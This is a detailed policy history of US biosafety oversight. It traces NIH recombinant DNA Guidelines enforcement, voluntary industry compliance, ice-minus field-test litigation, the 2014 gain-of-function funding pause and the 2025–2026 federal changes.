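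Cline had applied to NIH for a new grant on 27 June 1980, weeks before he treated the patients. The project concerned mouse cells and involved neither human subjects nor recombinant DNA. NIH awarded the grant, which began in April 1981, while an NIH committee was still investigating him. In January 1982 NIH told UCLA that it would withhold the remaining instalments, worth $162,283. It also put conditions on his other grants and required him to get prior NIH approval for research on people or with recombinant DNA. Cook-Deegan writes that Cline lost several grants, but the board's decision, which is closer to the events, describes the loss of only one.

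Cline appealed, complaining that UCLA's committee was slow and lacked expertise, and that he had been punished too harshly. The board ruled against him in August 1982. It explained that NIH had no grant for this type of human experiment to cancel, because Cline would have needed the approvals he lacked to apply for one. NIH's "only recourse" was to deny him money for related research. A funder can use grant conditions to punish privately funded work in this way, but only if the person or institution responsible has some other grant to lose.

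### Should a funder police its own grantees?

The San Francisco case gives some support to Chargaff's objection that NIH should not police the research it paid for. Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have passed a stricter law if the breach had become known in the spring of 1977, while it was considering its bills. Stetten knew about the breach and, by Rutter's account, agreed with him not to disclose it formally. That account does not prove that Stetten was protecting NIH's position, but an independent regulator would have had less reason to keep quiet.

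But NIH's closeness to researchers helped it catch Cline. Its own scientists heard the gossip, and NIH questioned UCLA a month before the newspaper story. An inspector visiting laboratories in Los Angeles would probably have found nothing, since the patients were in Israel and Italy.

Neither argument shows how many violations went undetected. Cook-Deegan knew of two in federally funded research, one in San Francisco and one at UCLA. The true number is almost certainly higher, because both were discovered largely through rumour.

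Defenders of funding conditions can reply that losing grants ends an academic career faster than a fine would. A university might pay a researcher's fine, but few could replace years of federal support. Withholding money is also easier than prosecuting someone. NIH had no set procedure for weighing violations when deciding whether to continue a grant, and the board asked only whether NIH had abused its discretion. The board added that it would not normally overturn the penalty for harshness alone.

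Cline's case supports this only in part. NIH took 18 months to withhold the money, and he remained a scientist. For three years he had to attach NIH's report to new applications for NIH money and for research on people or with recombinant DNA. Cook-Deegan judges the punishment fair and thinks the greatest damage was to Cline's reputation, since most molecular biologists still knew his name more than 15 years later. A regulator's public finding against him might have hurt just as much.

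The threat of losing grants also failed to deter him, even though he was applying for one at the time. A funding condition is weakest when the reward for breaking it is larger than the grant. He stood to become the first person to treat a patient with gene therapy, and the San Francisco group stood to win a race and a valuable patent.

Most researchers followed the Guidelines anyway, and money was probably not their only reason. Cook-Deegan thinks they complied at first because they were worried about the hazards, and later because they understood that a breach could make the whole field lose public support. That motive would also apply to scientists without grants.

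NIH did not carry out its broadest threat, to cut off all of an institution's recombinant DNA funding, at San Francisco, Harvard or UCLA. Such a cutoff is hard to use because it would punish many researchers who had no part in the breach. The threat could still have encouraged university administrators to supervise their staff, but it also gave them a reason to keep violations quiet.

### The rules in 2026

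The Guidelines are still in force and now cover synthetic as well as recombinant nucleic acids. NIH (2025) announced a Biosafety Modernization Initiative on 9 September 2025. On 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy to replace the Guidelines, with comments due by 19 October, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

The draft would keep the rules as a condition of award but apply them to more kinds of research. According to a comparison table in NIH (2026), it would cover toxins, prions and natural organisms that cause human disease, as well as genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms other than plants. A company-funded university project using an unmodified virus is outside the present Guidelines but would probably come under the new policy. Many universities already send such work to their biosafety committees, and Shipp and Patterson reported in 2003 that institutions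 often did so although NIH did not require it.

An institution would give NIH a written assurance that it will comply, which would replace registering a committee and updating its membership each year. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. Universities already make a similar promise about research on people, and Cline broke the one UCLA had given.

Some of the changes would relax the rules. A single committee member could approve certain lower-risk experiments for the whole committee, which the Guidelines do not allow. Committees could also lower the containment for some projects without asking NIH.

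The draft would also make violations harder to hide. Since June 2025 institutions have had to publish the minutes of their biosafety committee meetings, but the public must still request incident reports under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the draft, institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website, even for minor incidents that need not be reported to NIH. They would also have to tell NIH about any violation, such as starting an experiment without the committee's approval. Rival scientists, journalists and neighbours could then learn of incidents without first hearing a rumour. But if a laboratory did not tell its own committee about a violation, as happened in San Francisco, the institution would have no report to post.

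## Why did companies follow rules that did not bind them?

By 1983, 51 companies had registered biosafety committees with NIH, according to Talbot, although NIH had no power over companies that took no money from it. The most likely reason is that following the rules was a small burden, while ignoring them could have weakened a company's position in court or encouraged Congress to pass a law. It is less clear how closely companies followed the rules inside their laboratories, because no government body had the job of checking.

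### What companies agreed to do

In January 1980, NIH added a section on voluntary compliance by companies, Part VI, to the Guidelines. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), an Office of Technology Assessment report to Congress, describes it as a parallel system of review, similar to the one for grant recipients. A company set up its own institutional biosafety committee, which approved projects as a university's committee would. The company could ask NIH to check that the committee's membership met the rules. It could also register experiments, ask how a rule applied, or have NIH certify a new host organism for carrying foreign DNA.

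NIH's review mattered most when a company wanted to grow a modified organism in bulk. The Guidelines prohibited work with more than 10 litres of culture unless the researchers had thoroughly characterised the DNA and shown that it contained no harmful sequences. NIH decided whether the DNA met this standard. Most academic experiments could stay below 10 litres, but a company could hardly make a drug for sale without exceeding that limit.

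From September 1979, a company that wanted to exceed the limit submitted an application describing its laboratory practices and containment equipment. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee reviewed it, and the director of NIH decided whether to approve it. Companies used this procedure for human insulin, growth hormone, interferon (a protein that helps the body fight viruses) and somatostatin (a hormone that limits the release of other hormones).

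In April 1980 NIH published containment levels for large-scale work. It asked companies to appoint a biological safety officer and, for work at the P3 level, to monitor workers' health. Five months later it stopped asking for details of the equipment, and applications only had to name the containment level. But a company still needed a new approval each time it increased a project's volume, which many people in industry considered unnecessary.

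The requirement did not last long. By 1984, according to the same office's chapter *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, only the institution's own biosafety committee had to review large-scale work.

### Protecting trade secrets

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal agency records, so a company that sent NIH its plans risked revealing them to competitors. The Act exempts trade secrets, and a criminal statute forbids officials to disclose them without legal authority, but the company had to rely on the government to judge what counted as a trade secret.

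Part VI reduced this risk by letting a company submit its documents for a preliminary check. The health department's Freedom of Information officer decided informally whether the department would have to release them on request. If so, the department returned them to the company. NIH also had to consult the company about the wording of any public notice on its application, and the advisory committee discussed such applications in closed meetings.

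These protections probably persuaded some companies to take part, but they also weakened the review. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a company could withhold important information as a trade secret even when the department disagreed. Some advisory committee members objected to closed sessions and refused to attend, so the committee discussed industry's applications without their expertise.

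The public could therefore learn more about academic research than about industrial production. A university's biosafety committee had to release its minutes on request, but neighbours of a company growing a similar organism in much larger volumes had no equivalent right to see how NIH had reviewed the company's plans.

### Doubts on the advisory committee

In May 1979 the advisory committee voted 9 to 6, with 6 abstentions, to support making the Guidelines mandatory for institutions without NIH funding. Califano, the HEW secretary, went ahead with a voluntary system.

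When the committee returned to the question in June 1980, members worried that the public would take their review of an industrial project as approval, which they had neither the authority nor the means to give. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds". She thought it achieved none of the aims of regulation and also gave up the advantages of having no regulation. Fredrickson, who was still director, insisted at the same meeting that NIH was not a regulator and should avoid becoming one.

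The committee also had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981, although it began reviewing industrial applications in September 1979. At a meeting in March 1980, members were unsure which federal or state safety rules already applied to drug companies' usual fermentation methods.

Most speakers at the June meeting wanted the regulatory agencies to take over, but those agencies were still studying the matter. Many committee members saw their own reviews as a stopgap. The stamp of approval that worried King may have helped companies. A firm about to sell the first drugs made by genetically modified bacteria could tell investors, doctors and neighbours that NIH had looked at its plans.

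### The threat of new laws

The Office of Technology Assessment names the threat of federal legislation, which companies had been trying to avoid, as one of two main constraints on them. The timing of industry's first promises supports this. The drug companies' trade association had adopted the NIH Guidelines by March 1977, when Congress was considering bills that would have covered private laboratories. A company that ignored the rules that year would have given supporters of those bills an example to cite.

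The threat of legislation explains the later years less well. The bills had failed by the end of 1978, and Congress ignored Stevenson's much weaker one in 1980, yet companies kept registering their committees. The Office of Technology Assessment worried in 1981 that firms new to the field might be tempted to take shortcuts, because they had not experienced the period when legislation seemed inevitable and were starting behind their competitors. By 1984 it had found no publicised evidence that companies were breaking the rules.

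In some places, including Berkeley, New York State and Maryland, state or local laws made the Guidelines as binding on companies as they were on universities.

But these laws covered only a small part of the country, and a company could build elsewhere. By 1981 states and towns were making little effort to pass more of them, and there was little activity under the existing ones. The laws may have had more influence as a warning, since a company that caused a local scare might have faced a new ordinance. A company with sites in several states also had reason to prefer one national standard. Both motives are plausible, but neither report from the Office of Technology Assessment shows that a particular company acted on them.

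### Did companies need to comply to get their products approved?

In December 1978, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its plan for recombinant DNA rules. A company developing insulin might well have then expected the agency to ask, before approving the drug, whether the company had followed the Guidelines.

The FDA decided that drugs made with recombinant DNA would need a new application, even if they were identical to drugs already on sale. But it did not make compliance with the Guidelines a condition of approval, according to *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*. Its manufacturing standards exist to protect the people who take a drug, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought the FDA probably could not use them to protect workers or the public from an escaped organism. Fear of the FDA may have influenced companies for a few years, but it is a weak explanation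 for compliance after that.

Companies had little to fear from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration either. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could set a safety standard only to deal with a significant risk. The agency could therefore act against known pathogens and toxins but not against hypothetical dangers, and nobody had shown that recombinant DNA harmed workers. It had set no standards for biotechnology by 1984.

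### Liability

Someone made ill by an organism that had escaped from a company could sue it for negligence. They would have to prove that the company had taken an unreasonable risk and that this had caused the illness. No court had yet decided what counted as reasonable care in genetic engineering, but the Office of Technology Assessment expected a court to look first at the NIH Guidelines. A company that had ignored them would almost certainly be found negligent, and could then avoid liability only if the injured person failed to prove another part of the case, such as causation.

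Liability law could therefore give a voluntary guideline some force over everyone, without a grant or a vote in Congress. Unlike a funding condition, it applied to Laboratory C. It also gave companies a reason to keep good records, since they would need evidence that they had followed the rules.

A company that followed the Guidelines could still lose a lawsuit, because courts had sometimes found a whole industry or profession careless. In 1974, for example, a court held that an eye doctor could be negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people of that age.

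The pressure from liability also had limits. It is hard to identify the microbe behind an illness and harder to trace its source. An engineered organism might be distinctive enough to trace, but if several companies used the same one, the injured person might not be able to show which company had released it. If an organism made many people mildly ill, few would find it worth suing. In a catastrophe the damages could exceed everything the company owned, so the threat of liability would be weakest for the accidents people feared most.

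The explanation that companies feared lawsuits is a lawyer's account of what a sensible company would do, not testimony from companies about their reasons. Nobody had shown that recombinant DNA had injured anyone. Liability insurers would have had the same reason to want their customers to follow the Guidelines, but that is also an inference from the law. The explanation seems good for large drug companies, which had other products and plenty of money to lose. A new company with little money had less to fear from a lawsuit.

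### Ties to universities

Some companies were bound by the Guidelines because they paid for work at a covered university or had their own NIH grant for recombinant DNA research. Some of the 51 registered committees may have belonged to these companies, so the figure may overstate voluntary compliance.

University scientists also brought the rules with them when they advised or joined companies. Many had already worked under the Guidelines, and a scandal at the company could damage the academic reputation of those who kept a university post. NIH had published detailed containment levels for most kinds of experiment, and a new company would have found it easier to use these than to write its own.

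### How much did compliance cost?

The Guidelines were becoming easier to follow every year. By 1981 researchers could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels, and about 97% no longer needed federal registration or review. Drug companies could easily accept the recommendations for large-scale work because they already took similar precautions to keep their products free from contamination. The public debate had started before most companies invested much in the technology, so they could build suitable facilities from the beginning.

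Because the rules demanded little more than good laboratory practice, even a small risk of a lawsuit or a new federal law was a good enough reason to follow them. For the same reason, companies' behaviour in the early 1980s is poor evidence of how they would have responded to a rule that stopped a profitable project.

The rules did hold companies back in a few cases. Two European groups gained a lead of about a year while the Guidelines prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus. Some European companies could clone genes in bacteria under conditions the American rules did not allow, and some drug companies lost time because they had to build better containment facilities. The Office of Technology Assessment calls the information on such disadvantages scanty.

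These cases are the best evidence that some companies followed the rules even when doing so hurt their business, since a company that ignored the rules would have had no reason to wait. But the companies may not have acted entirely by choice. American companies often depended on university scientists for this kind of research, and those scientists could lose their grants for breaking the rules.

Most companies had little to gain by defying the American rules, and moving their research abroad would not have helped them for long. West Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom applied their own guidelines to all recombinant DNA research, whoever paid for it. Japan's guidelines technically covered only government-funded work, but companies there needed government permission to use more than 20 litres of culture, and only six had obtained it. By 1984 the American rules were the least restrictive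 among the six countries compared in *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*.

### How good is the evidence that companies complied?

Johnson, writing for the Congressional Research Service in 1982, states twice that "most industries" had decided to follow the Guidelines voluntarily. She gives no figures and does not say who had checked. The statement may be true, but it describes companies' decisions, which are easier to establish than whether they actually followed the Guidelines.

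The Office of Technology Assessment was more careful, reporting in 1981 that there was no evidence of noncompliance by industry. But this is weak evidence that companies complied, because there was little checking for violations. NIH had approved some early large-scale applications on the condition that it could inspect the facilities, and it carried out at least one inspection. After September 1980, each company's own biosafety committee decided whether the facilities met the required standard. Members of the advisory committee could still visit, but only to gather information.

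Scientists from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal agency, inspected several manufacturers' factories to learn what risks workers faced. The agency had no power to enforce the Guidelines.

The 51 registered committees are the firmest number available, but registration shows only that NIH had checked who sat on each committee. It does not show how often the committees met, whether they rejected any projects, or whether researchers followed their instructions. The number of companies using recombinant DNA at the time is also unclear, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate. Companies that planned to ignore the rules would have had little reason to register.

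Violations would also have been harder to discover in a company than in a university. The breaches at San Francisco and UCLA became known largely through rumour, but company scientists usually promise to keep their work secret and have fewer visitors from rival laboratories.

One option the Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress was to require every institution using recombinant DNA to report its work to the government for a limited number of years. One purpose would have been to find out whether voluntary compliance was effective, which suggests that nobody knew. The office expected this to create more paperwork for companies, universities and the government. Congress did not adopt the option.

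There is fairly good evidence that companies developing well-known drugs submitted their plans to NIH, because their applications left a record. There is much less evidence about companies that were not yet close to selling anything, and about everyday practice in any company. The strongest argument that most companies complied is that they had little reason not to.

### The ice-minus bacterium

A dispute with higher stakes arose over the first field tests of genetically engineered bacteria. Some bacteria that live on leaves help ice crystals form, which damages crops in a light frost. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had altered the bacteria so that they no longer did this, and wanted to spray the "ice-minus" form on plants, hoping it would replace the natural bacteria.

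NIH had relaxed its 1976 ban on deliberate releases so that it could approve individual releases after its advisory committee reviewed them. The university received NIH money for recombinant DNA research, so it needed NIH's approval for the test, which NIH gave.

In September 1983, shortly before the test was due to begin, opponents sued to stop it. They included the Foundation on Economic Trends and its best-known figure, Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering. Their case depended on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. They could use it against NIH because NIH had approved the test.

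The district court ruled for the plaintiffs in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* in May 1984. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, NIH had changed its rules on releases, started approving them case by case, and approved the university's test. The court faulted how NIH had taken these steps and barred it from approving releases.

In February 1985, the appeals court lifted the general ban on approving releases but blocked the Berkeley test until NIH had assessed its effects. The court agreed that NIH had not properly considered whether the test needed a full environmental impact statement, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the appeal.

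The opponents had also asked the court to stop NIH from approving releases by private companies. The district court refused in June 1985, according to the Pink Sheet, a newsletter for the drug industry. It ruled that NIH was allowed, but not required, to review companies' proposals. A year earlier, the staff of a congressional subcommittee chaired by Al Gore had urged NIH's advisory committee to stop reviewing projects that received no NIH money.

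Asking NIH for approval had become less attractive to companies. NIH could refuse to review a test that a company volunteered, and if it did approve the test, its approval would give opponents a federal decision to challenge in court, which they would otherwise lack. The request for an injunction failed in 1985, but companies had seen that voluntary review could involve them in a lawsuit.

By then the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was claiming authority over such releases. In 1977 its administrator had told a Senate subcommittee that it was not at all clear whether a living organism could count as a "chemical substance" under the Toxic Substances Control Act. At a congressional hearing in June 1983, the agency said that genetically modified organisms released into the environment did count. The Act would let the EPA require notice before production began, but the agency had little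 experience of genetics. It would also have to take legal action if a company supplied too little information.

The EPA also had powers under pesticide law, which it used to give Advanced Genetic Sciences an experimental use permit to test frost-preventing bacteria outdoors. The Foundation on Economic Trends and others then sued the EPA over the permit. Judge Hogan (1986) ruled in March 1986 that the permit complied with the pesticide statute, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

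The two bacteria had the same purpose, but the rules applied to them for different reasons. NIH could stop the university's test because the university received federal funding. The pesticide statute applied to Advanced Genetic Sciences whether or not it had ever received a grant. If Laboratory C had wanted to spray a similar bacterium on a field in 1986, it could have lawfully ignored NIH but not the EPA.

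### Why a company would register a committee today

NIH kept the section on voluntary compliance in its Guidelines after the regulatory agencies became involved, and the 1994 edition still included it. By then, another federal agency with authority over an experiment could approve most of the work that would otherwise have needed NIH's approval. Growing more than 10 litres of culture needed only the local biosafety committee's approval, so a company that chose to comply could make most decisions itself.

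The original motives are weaker now. Congress has shown little sign of reviving the 1977 bills, and companies have decades of experience with recombinant DNA. Liability still gives them a reason to follow the accepted safety standard, and a registered committee is a simple way to show that they have done so.

Companies that develop gene therapies have a more direct reason to follow the rules, because they have to test the therapies on patients, often at university hospitals. If a hospital receives NIH support for recombinant DNA research, the Guidelines also cover the company's trial there, and a biosafety committee must approve the trial before it starts. The company therefore needs to know the rules, and it will need a registered committee if it later accepts an NIH grant for its own recombinant DNA research.

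## What did the 2014 gain-of-function funding pause stop?

The pause, which began on 17 October 2014, stopped new federal money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. It did not apply to researchers who took no federal money. NIH halted 21 projects and later let 10 of them go ahead. Officials planned for the pause to last less than a year, but it lasted more than three years.

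SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases that coronaviruses cause. MERS was still infecting people in the Middle East when the pause began.

### From publication to funding

In 2011 two research groups produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier, whose Dutch laboratory did some of this work with US funding, wanted to learn how bird flu might evolve to spread among people, according to KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). Critics feared that the altered virus might escape, or that someone might use the published results to recreate it.

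The government first tried to deal with the danger at the point of publication by consulting the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises federal agencies on research open to misuse. NSABB (2016) reports that it found legal and practical barriers to removing the sensitive details and eventually recommended publishing revised versions of both papers in full. The government cannot order changes to a paper it does not own or control, and it does not own the results of research it supports through grants. In its draft of *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), NSABB's working group concluded that oversight may work best before and during an experiment.

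In 2012 flu researchers agreed to suspend certain H5N1 experiments. As in 1974, scientists restricted their own work and faced no penalty for breaking the agreement. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the moratorium lasted about a year. Meanwhile NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tightened their safety rules for the virus. In February 2013 NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), began to require a review before funding any proposal that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. It later extended the requirement to H7N9, another bird flu virus. HHS had reviewed only a handful of projects when the 2014 pause began.

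In 2014, a series of accidents at federal laboratories involving anthrax, smallpox and bird flu reopened the question, although none involved gain-of-function experiments. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014), a briefing for Congress, reports that officials found undeclared pathogens in insecure laboratories and workers who might have been exposed without protection. Some of these failures were at the CDC, which regulated security at other laboratories. That made it harder to accept a university's assurance that it could contain an altered flu virus.

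### What the pause covered

The U.S. Government (2014) withheld new funding from projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make an influenza, MERS or SARS virus more harmful to mammals, or easier for them to catch through the air. The pause applied to all influenza viruses, including seasonal ones.

Whether the pause covered a project depended on the result an informed person would expect, whatever the researcher's purpose. A vaccine project could be covered if one of its steps was likely to make the virus more dangerous. An experiment that unexpectedly had this effect would not have broken the rule when it began. Because experts can disagree about what to expect, the funding agency decided doubtful cases one at a time.

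The U.S. Government (2014) said in its answers to common questions that the pause applied to research that would create viruses with certain attributes. Scientists could still track circulating flu strains, study natural viruses if their tests were unlikely to make the viruses more dangerous, and work on isolated genes that could not produce an infectious virus. Computer modelling was exempt unless the project also involved work with actual viruses that met the definition.

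These exclusions make sense for a pause that followed laboratory accidents, because computer modeling cannot infect laboratory workers. But they made the pause less useful for addressing the fear behind the publication dispute, that information might help someone make a dangerous virus.

### Three degrees of force

The pause's effect on a project depended on how the government paid for it. Agencies would not release new funding for experiments that met the definition. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) also ruled out continuation funding, the later instalments of an existing award. NIH still accepted applications for the affected research, and reviewers scored them without regard to the pause. If an application was otherwise successful, NIH staff could try to redirect the project towards experiments that the pause did not cover.

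Work under existing contracts had to stop. Officials called the pause voluntary for work under existing grants, and the government asked researchers with other funding to join it. Grant holders were under much more pressure to comply than anyone else the government asked. A grant-funded laboratory that declined could continue only until its current instalment ran out, because NIH would not pay the next one, while a company that declined lost no funding.

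The letters some researchers received from NIH read as orders. Fouchier received stop-work orders that October. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, told NSABB that hers covered projects tracking circulating flu viruses, according to KBIA (2014). The pause was not supposed to affect such work, as the government repeated in its answers the following month.

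Of the five laboratories, the pause restricted A, which had a federal grant, and D, the foreign laboratory with an American subaward. Neither could get new federal money for the experiment, and both would have had to stop at once if they had been working under a contract. Laboratory B, the company-paid project at the same university as A, could continue because the pause, unlike the NIH Guidelines, had no institution-wide condition. Laboratories C and E, which had no federal money, were only asked to pause.

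The select agent rules, which apply regardless of who funds the work, closed part of this gap within the United States. The list included the SARS virus, the dangerous form of H5N1 and the 1918 pandemic flu virus. A company holding any of these had to register, pass FBI background checks and accept inspections. But the rules mainly govern who may hold a pathogen and how they must handle it, and only a few kinds of experiment need special approval. The MERS virus was not on the list, so the rules would not have covered a company that altered it.

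The gap was probably small in practice because most of the money was federal, as it was for recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. Shea points out that HHS was the main funder. None of the government's notices included a way to find out how many other researchers had agreed to stop.

### Which projects stopped, and which were exempt

NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. It wrote to ask the lead researchers whether the pause applied to their experiments. The letters went to at least 14 institutions, according to Shea. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that pays for most such research, had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year alone, so the pause directly affected a very small share of its work.

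According to NSABB, NIAID read the definition broadly and at first paused more projects than the policy turned out to cover. When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins told reporters that it had halted 21 projects and that NIH had funded 10 of them through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Five of the 10 concerned flu and five MERS, according to TheBlaze (2017), citing The New York Times.

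To grant an exemption, the head of the funding agency had to decide in writing that the research was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. A researcher first applied to the staff who managed the award, who considered whether the pause covered the experiment and, if so, whether the experiment might qualify for an exemption. At NIH, only the director could approve one. NIAID took into account the purpose of the research, whether treatments or vaccines existed, whether there was a safer method, how well officials could supervise the work, and what might happen if nobody did it.

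The MERS projects had the clearest case for an exemption. The researchers wanted to adapt the virus to make mice ill so that they could test drugs and vaccines on them. Mice are mammals, so the pause covered the experiments even though the scientists thought the changes were unlikely to make the virus worse for people. Matthew Frieman, a MERS researcher at the University of Maryland, told NSABB in October that this was potentially "the worst time" for a pause, since a dozen more people had fallen ill in recent weeks.

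Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the 2011 flu experiments, agreed that the pause should not cover this work. He pointed out that no MERS or SARS researcher was trying to make the viruses more contagious in humans. In December 2014, the day after a public meeting, Frieman and others heard they could resume. NIH exempted all five MERS mouse projects and two flu projects that week.

The critics who thought the pause too broad were therefore right about MERS, and the government corrected the mistake within two months because the announcement allowed agency heads to make exceptions. But the funder was again judging its own projects, and it exempted nearly half of them. NSABB considered NIAID's process rigorous but noted that it did not include experts in law, ethics and national security, as HHS's reviews of H5N1 research had.

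Some researchers also stopped work that the pause may never have covered. Ryan Ritterson worked for Gryphon Scientific, the contractor that assessed the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research for the government. He told NSABB's meeting in May 2016 that many researchers had stopped because they feared the moratorium might apply to them. He was speaking as a member of the public and gave no figures, but his firm had interviewed 86 people for the assessment, including flu and coronavirus researchers (Meyer and Casagrande 2016, *Additional Interview Data*).

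Ritterson asked NSABB to recommend that the government name contacts who could tell researchers when the rules did not cover their work. Agencies were already supposed to answer such questions in 2014, so either researchers did not ask or the answers did not reassure them. A laboratory that depends on federal grants has good reason to be cautious, because it gains little by testing the limits of a funder's rule.

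### Why one year became three

The original timetable allowed six months for NSABB to write its advice and for a conference on it at the National Academies, and three months for the government to turn the advice into policy. The pause had no end date and would last until the government adopted a new policy, so every delay in the discussions prolonged it.

NSABB took until May 2015 to settle how to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon then carried out the assessment, an ethicist wrote a separate analysis, and the National Academies held a second conference in March 2016. NSABB unanimously approved its final advice on 24 May 2016, 19 months after the pause began (CIDRAP News, *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*).

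Fouchier had predicted in 2014 that a numerical comparison of risks and benefits would be "close to impossible", and that someone would eventually have to make a judgement. The result partly supports him. NSABB found the data so uncertain that the assessment was hard to interpret. It proposed principles for judging each project rather than a list of forbidden experiments, but it accepted that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify the risks.

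On 9 January 2017, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*, which allowed each agency to end its own pause once it had adopted a suitable review process. HHS took another 11 months to do this, and NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017.

A three-year wait could take up most of a typical research grant, but the laboratories did not necessarily lose the money. According to HHS, the funds for the paused parts of two flu projects went to other research under the same awards. This made the pause easier on the laboratories, and probably easier for NIH to continue.

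### The review that replaced the pause

NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) announced that funding could resume under a new HHS review. The review applied to research likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". Such a pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death, and someone must have increased its transmissibility, virulence or both. Natural pathogens and those that resulted from surveillance or vaccine production did not count.

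The new definition covered any pathogen, not just the three kinds of virus covered by the pause. But it required the pathogen to be both highly contagious and highly dangerous in humans, while the pause had applied if either property was likely to increase in any mammal. A virus altered only to make mice ill would probably have fallen outside the new rules.

Under HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), NIH or another HHS agency first identified the projects that met the definition. A group with expertise in science, safety, law, ethics and security then reviewed them. Each project had to satisfy eight criteria. For example, the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, which ruled out creating pathogens that were unlikely to arise naturally. The benefits also had to justify the risks, no safer method could answer the question equally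 well, and the laboratory had to be able to do the work safely. The group could recommend funding the project, refusing it or changing it, but the agency decided.

Collins said this was not "a particularly significant change", because NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thought the review was too weak because it did not explicitly require the benefits to exceed the risks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, welcomed a formal process but thought a proper review would reject such experiments. He objected that the rule about safer methods would not stop the most dangerous work, because only dangerous experiments can answer some questions.

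Supporters of the research disagreed with its critics more about its value than about the procedure. Samuel Stanley, the chairman of NSABB, argued that more dangerous strains would evolve anyway and that scientists needed to recognise them early.

HHS says four projects have gone through the review. The first two were the flu projects whose money NIH had redirected, both on the spread of bird flu viruses between mammals. The group reviewed them in 2018 and recommended changes, which became conditions of the awards, and NIAID released the funds in 2019. HHS's list does not show what happened to the other nine projects that had no exemption. Some probably turned out to fall outside the pause, since NIAID had first applied it so broadly.

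HHS's review group rejected the high-risk parts of two later projects, referred in 2019 and 2024. NIAID funded the rest of the first project and none of the second. The reviewers were therefore willing to refuse funding, which Lipsitch and Ebright had reason to doubt in 2017. But the group reviewed only four projects in all those years, which could mean that few researchers proposed such work or that NIH interpreted the definition narrowly. The funding agencies chose which projects to refer. Although the White House had encouraged agencies to place oversight in offices independent of the branch that paid for the research, HHS's group had that independence only after a referral.

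The government did not pause this kind of research again until 2025.

### Advice on research without federal money

NSABB's 2016 advice went further than the rules that followed it. The board's main task was to advise on federal funding, but members thought it inconsistent to supervise dangerous experiments only when the government paid for them. In Recommendation 5, the board therefore asked the government to consider ways of overseeing all gain-of-function research of concern conducted in the United States or by American companies, including abroad, "regardless of funding source". Such oversight would have covered Laboratories B and C.

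NSABB did not choose a legal method. Gerald Epstein, the White House official coordinating the new policy, reminded the board that its advice was not binding and that some of it would be harder to turn into policy than the rest. Recommendation 5 was probably the hardest, because it would generally have needed a statute.

In January 2017 OSTP acknowledged that revising the existing funding rules would not fully carry out the recommendation. It proposed that, after a first evaluation of the new reviews, White House staff begin to consider whether to propose other mechanisms. The proposal did not commit anyone to making a rule, and the guidance did not bind the agencies.

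When the pause ended in December 2017, Lipsitch still wanted the restrictions to cover privately funded experiments. The HHS framework applied only to research that HHS was considering paying for, so a company could do the same experiment with its own money without a review.

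## What did the 2025 suspension and the 2026 policy change?

The 2025 suspension stopped federal payments for a much wider range of experiments than the 2014 pause did, and NIH refused to consider exceptions. The policy of July 2026 then barred every federal agency from funding the most dangerous work. It also put more of an institution's money at risk, gave part of the review to a body outside the funding agency, and required universities to report certain research that others fund. Neither measure made anyone stop a privately funded experiment.

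### What the order told agencies to do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before a policy issued by the Biden administration in 2024 was due to take effect. The 2024 policy combined the rules on making pathogens more likely to cause a pandemic with those on "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could use to cause harm. Institutions with federal funding had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Trump gave the White House science office, OSTP, 120 days to revise or replace the policy, and NIH withdrew its own instructions for it on 7 May.

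In the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, Trump told agencies to immediately end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. He told them to suspend funding for such research in the United States at least until the new policy was ready. Agency heads could make exceptions if they reported them to OSTP.

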